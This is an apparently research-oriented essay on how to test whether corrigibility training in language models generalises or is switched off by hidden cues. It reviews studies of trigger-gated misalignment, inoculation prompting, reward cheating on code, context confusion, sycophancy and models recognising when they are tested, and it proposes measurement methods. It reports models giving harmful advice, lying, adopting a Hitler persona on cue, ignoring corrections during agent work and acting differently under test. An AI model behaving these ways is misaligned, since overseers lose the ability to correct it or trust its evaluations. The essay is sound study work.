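The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model can learn the behaviour without becoming worse in general. One experiment again trained on insecure code, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers under several harmless system prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant", while the original model and a model trained on secure code did not.

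The cues were even harder to predict in an experiment with a dataset that makes GPT-4.1 answer as Hitler whenever the user asks for a certain answer format. To inoculate the models, the researchers added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without a system prompt, nine of the ten trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler, compared with 31 per cent of the time without inoculation. With the training prompt, they nearly always did. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and raised the rate to 90 per cent in others, although the models differed only in their random seed. When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

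Even training data that researchers had considered harmless can make a model misbehave in particular contexts. Earlier work used requests for insecure code for teaching purposes as a control, because models trained on them behaved well. When Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with only 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

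Two changes to the training data reduced prompt-triggered misalignment. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, rather than another model's, cut misalignment from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent under the exact training prompt, and to zero under the similar and opposite prompts. The same change did little for Qwen3-32B. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 per cent when the training examples included reasoning and 6.3 per cent when the researchers removed it. A company could try both changes with its corrigibility dialogues, though nobody has shown that they help there.

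Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular cues, and that the three remedies act mainly on the general ones. Given the right cue, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and lied about subjects unrelated to their training. Because this behaviour is so broad, the cues are switching on dispositions rather than patches. However, all the experiments used fairly small amounts of supervised fine-tuning, and none used reinforcement learning.

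For corrigibility, it is more useful to read these results as showing how good behaviour can be switched off. Most of the data in a typical mixture was harmless and encouraged good behaviour, yet a formatting instruction was enough to switch it off. The company's corrigibility dialogues will also be part of a mixture. If the rest includes agent tasks that reward the model only for finishing, the usual features of an agent task might switch off deference.

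### Safety training that stopped at chat

The code-cheating model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had a gate of this kind. Dubiński and colleagues recount that safety training in chat reduced the model's misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some agent tasks.

This is the closest published parallel to the company's problem, because good behaviour taught in chat didn't carry over to agent work. The training process was also more realistic than in the small fine-tunes above. But the finding concerns misalignment in general, so we can't infer from it how far training on shutdown or permissions would spread.

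MacDiarmid and colleagues also reported that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and that Anthropic had begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest it did better there than in their own experiments because the model learned from its own outputs and reasoned throughout, and because cheating on code is less harmful than some of the behaviours they trained. But the tests also left out the inoculation prompt. If that explains much of the difference, some of the misalignment may remain and appear only when the prompt is present.

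### Deference in the wrong place

A fine-tuned model can also carry a behaviour into contexts where it is inappropriate. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were correct in their own setting. After training on a dataset that encouraged people to keep and share research data, the models gave similar advice about app users' personal data, and misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4 per cent to between 11.9 and 31.2 per cent. Advice on selecting farm animals by sex also carried over to questions about people, and the effect was even larger.

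Rewording the questions reduced the problem but didn't remove it, even when the new versions avoided the 20 most influential words. The problem barely showed up in general tests, where no model gave more than 2 per cent misaligned answers to the standard emergent-misalignment questions. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 privacy-related training examples did not reliably help. Adding 50 good answers about users' privacy returned the rate to its original level.

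Corrigibility data could cause the same confusion even if every example in it is good. A model that learns to hand over work when its operator asks might also hand it over to a stranger whose message has the same structure. Reading the training data would not reveal this, so the tester has to give the model such a message from a stranger.

Bakman and colleagues also looked at the cause of context confusion. In the original models, questions from the two settings already produced similar activations, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. Adding the average shift from the training questions to the original model's activations on the test questions produced more misaligned answers than adding a random vector. The directions for misbehaviour in different subjects were nearly at right angles, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment found cosine similarities above 0.8 between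 directions learned from different datasets. Context confusion therefore looks more like a patch that has spread to a neighbouring subject than a general disposition to misbehave.

### Recognition of tests

Signs that a conversation is a test could also act as a gate, which is a problem because every experiment in this field is a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a difference between tests and real use in the activations of six open models with roughly 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, each presenting the same task once as a real user's request and once as an evaluation. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's gave a direction that separated benchmark questions from real users' messages in all six models. At the best layer, the score was above 0.7, where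 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark. On individual prompts, the internal reading predicted such remarks about as poorly as random directions did. But steering towards the "test" side made three of the four steered models more likely to mention a test. A model's silence is therefore not reliable evidence that it hasn't recognised the situation.

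Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in subject, style and length, so some of the separation may reflect format, as it did for one feature in Gemma 3 1B. They measured what the models said about tests, but did not check whether the models behaved better when they recognised one. In the two Olmo models, the distinction was already present before any fine-tuning, so corrigibility training could connect deference to an existing test detector without having to create one.

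A direct check is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic has done this with several Claude models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppression sometimes increased misaligned responses in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the system card (the report Anthropic publishes with a model), quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere. Hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the same pattern and little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, the last of which is the closest to corrigibility. In Opus 4.7, the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models, though still modest.

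These results give some reason to think that recognising a test is not the main cause of good behaviour in these models. They don't settle the matter, partly because the suppression may be incomplete. According to thezvi, steering reduced Opus 4.6's spoken awareness of being tested more than its unspoken awareness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the related criticism that the methods used for that later model underestimate its awareness of tests, though it does not conclude that the model is unsafe. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

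The Opus 4.6 card raises a competing explanation for the increase in misuse. The model may recognise malicious requests partly by suspecting a test. If so, suppressing that suspicion would also make it worse at spotting real malicious requests. A researcher could check by applying the same suppression to real users' recorded misuse attempts that the model does not take for tests. If cooperation rises just as much, the suppression has probably damaged the model's ability to recognise misuse.

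The same experiment would work for corrigibility. The researcher would suppress test recognition in the trained model and in the reference fine-tune, compare how much deference each loses, and ask both which permissions they currently have. A model might also recognise a test and behave well to avoid being changed. Good results on tests it recognises would then be poor evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

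### Where to look for a gate

Cues from the training data are the best place to start. The researcher lists the features that distinguish the corrigibility examples from the rest of the training data, such as a fixed system prompt or a line identifying the operator, and removes each in turn from prompts on which the model defers. If a cue establishes the operator's authority, the researcher has to establish that authority another way, since a model should not defer without it.

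The rest of the training data matters just as much, so the researcher can take a request the model accepts and add the template, tool names or standing instructions of the company's agent tasks. Some versions should contradict the original cue and others should share only a few words with it, because both kinds worked in the Hitler experiment.

Testing changes of format requires less knowledge of the training. A script can present the same request in chat, in an agent's log, as a form to fill in, or in another language, with reasoning on and off. Because format affects any model's behaviour, the comparison across contexts again uses the gain in deference over the reference fine-tune. If this gain falls close to zero in a context where the reference left plenty of room for improvement, a gate is likely.

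Activations can help to choose which contexts to test. The work on context confusion suggests measuring how much of the shift that training caused in its own context reappears in another. For a context c, let δ(c) be the average difference between the trained model's activations and the reference's at the last token of the prompt. Then

share of shift(c) = δ(c) · δ(training) / (δ(training) · δ(training))

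The share is 1 if the whole shift reappears and 0 if none of it does. Measuring it takes one pass per prompt through each model and doesn't require generating answers, so a researcher can screen thousands of contexts and then test behaviour where the share looks unexpected. The method adapts measurements by Bakman and colleagues, and nobody has yet tried it on corrigibility. The figures below are invented.

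| Context | Share of shift | Deference, reference | Deference, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator announces a shutdown in chat | 1.0 | 40% | 90% |
| Operator revokes a permission in chat | 0.8 | 45% | 85% |
| The same, with a coding template | 0.2 | 44% | 50% |
| The same, during agent work | 0.1 | 45% | 47% |
| Stranger demands a halt in chat | 0.7 | 10% | 55% |

The coding template and agent work seem to switch the behaviour off. The model also has the opposite fault of showing the behaviour where it shouldn't, since the shift is nearly as large for a stranger as for the operator, and the model now defers to strangers far more than before.

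Once the researcher has one context with deference and one without, they can use the candidate feature to find roughly where in the model deference is switched off. If the feature is weak when the agent ignores the operator, the switch happens before the feature is computed, and the model may not represent the message as a correction at all. If the feature is equally strong in both contexts, the switch happens later, or another goal outweighs deference. The researcher can test either explanation by swapping activations between the two contexts.

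### Repairing a gate can entrench the wrong behaviour

One obvious way to remove a gate is consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers to related prompts, for example with and without a cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried seven versions of it on 108 model organisms with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Misbehaviour fell in 72 per cent of runs on models with emergent misalignment and 63 per cent of runs on models that cheated for reward. Sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent of runs and rose in most of the others.

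Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to weaken behaviours that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthen stable ones. That explanation is incomplete, because fine-tuning models on their own answers, without selecting for consistency, reduced emergent misalignment and cheating about as often as consistency training did. However, this simpler training did not increase sycophancy, so the risk of increasing it seems to come from the consistency methods.

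Their sycophantic models uncomfortably resemble the company's. During training, users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them, but afterwards it confirmed wrong answers too. The company's dialogues likewise contain only people with authority whom the model ought to obey. If the model learned to agree with everyone, making it more consistent could entrench that habit. The danger may be smaller for a finished chat model, since consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but hardly at all in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

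However the researcher repairs the model, the contexts used in the repair become training data. If the model later passes tests in those contexts, that is weak evidence about whether other conditions switch the behaviour off, so the researcher needs new contexts for testing.

### Why the search cannot be exhaustive

Cues can combine, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Twenty properties of a prompt with two values each, such as chat or agent and English or not, give 1,048,576 combinations, or over 31 million answers at 30 prompts per combination. Changing one property at a time takes only 20 comparisons, but it misses cases where the behaviour switches off only under a combination of conditions, such as when the model is working as an agent and the job is nearly finished.

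Random sampling can put an upper limit on how often the behaviour is likely to fail. If the model defers in all of 300 contexts drawn at random from its real use, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail to defer in no more than about 1 per cent of such contexts (3/300). At that rate, an agent that receives 100,000 corrections a year could still ignore up to about 1,000. The limit applies only to the kind of use sampled, and companies often introduce new tools and customers after testing.

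Weak effects are easy to miss even with the right cue. At the 0.41 per cent rate found after training on 10,000 chats, a tester would need about 730 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a practitioner who didn't know the harmful training data would guess the cues, and an outsider testing a released model wouldn't know that data either.

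### Combining the results

If the company's model has passed every earlier test, the researcher can use Bayes' rule to work out how much that should change their mind. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before testing by the chance that a model of that kind would pass, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. These figures are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Before testing | Chance of passing every test | Product | After testing |
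|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 64% |
| Gated disposition | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 32% |
| Bundle of patches | 0.4 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 4% |

The tests have nearly excluded patches. A general disposition was twice as likely as a gated one beforehand, though, and it still is. Both have the same chance of passing, so that ratio would stay the same however many further tests the researcher ran in the same contexts. With patches ruled out completely, the probabilities would be 67 and 33 per cent. (The calculation leaves out a model that agrees with everyone, on the assumption that separate tests with strangers have excluded it.)

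Only a search for gates, the conditions that switch the behaviour off, can change the odds that the disposition is general. If a search had a 50 per cent chance of finding a gate where one existed, finding none would raise those odds from 2:1 to 4:1. For the same result to raise them to 19:1, a 95 per cent probability, the search would need about an 89 per cent chance of finding an existing gate.

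Nobody knows how likely a search is to find a gate that arose by accident. A company could estimate this by having one team train model organisms with known gates and another team search for the gates without being told what they are. Finding 18 out of 20 would suggest a success rate of about 90 per cent for gates similar to the planted ones.

The figure of 0.033 is also doubtful because it is correct only if the three tests are independent and a patched model passes each one 32 per cent of the time (0.32³ ≈ 0.033). The tests are not independent. Patches that share a detector can pass the shared-feature test and the ablation test for the same reason. If the researcher uses the same scenarios throughout, a cue common to all of them can affect every result. The peculiarities of a single training run can also affect every result.

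If a patched model that passes the first test has a 70 per cent chance of passing each of the others, its chance of passing all three becomes 0.32 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.157. With the other figures unchanged, the probabilities after testing are 57 per cent for a general disposition, 28 per cent for a gated one and 15 per cent for patches. The probability of patches is more than four times the 3.5 per cent in the first calculation, although the observed results are the same. Using separate scenarios for each test and training several copies of the model would make the tests less dependent on one another.

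The table sets out the criteria, how far current methods support each, and what can imitate a general disposition.

| Criterion | Readiness | Main mimic | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference survives paraphrase | Ready, needs only the model's answers | A patch tied to retained words or to the meaning of one kind of request | Avoid the shared vocabulary, then change the kind of correction |
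| Deference extends to new kinds of correction | Ready if the tester controls the training data | Agreement with whoever is speaking | Score requests from strangers separately |
| Training changed relevant features | Usable on open models, but labels can mislead | Changes that any fine-tuning would cause | Compare with reference fine-tunes and several training runs |
| One feature, or a related group, is active across oversight situations | Demonstrated for emergent misalignment, not for corrigibility training | A shared detector with separate rules | Steer the feature on a kind of correction absent from training |
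| Removing the feature reduces deference in held-out scenarios | Methods exist, but results need many controls | Loss of recognition, or general damage | Ask about current permissions and test ordinary tasks |
| Deference relies on tokens common to all contexts | Experimental | A gate stored at those tokens | Swap activations between contexts |
| No condition switches deference off | Experimental and never complete | A gate that depends on an untested cue | Use cues from all the training data, and measure the search with planted gates |

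If the agent understands that it has lost its write access and uses the old password anyway, that is direct evidence of a limit to its deference, whatever the internal tests found. If the behaviour survives an ablation, that is much weaker evidence against a general disposition, because other features may have taken over. When the two kinds of test disagree, the behavioural result should usually count for more.
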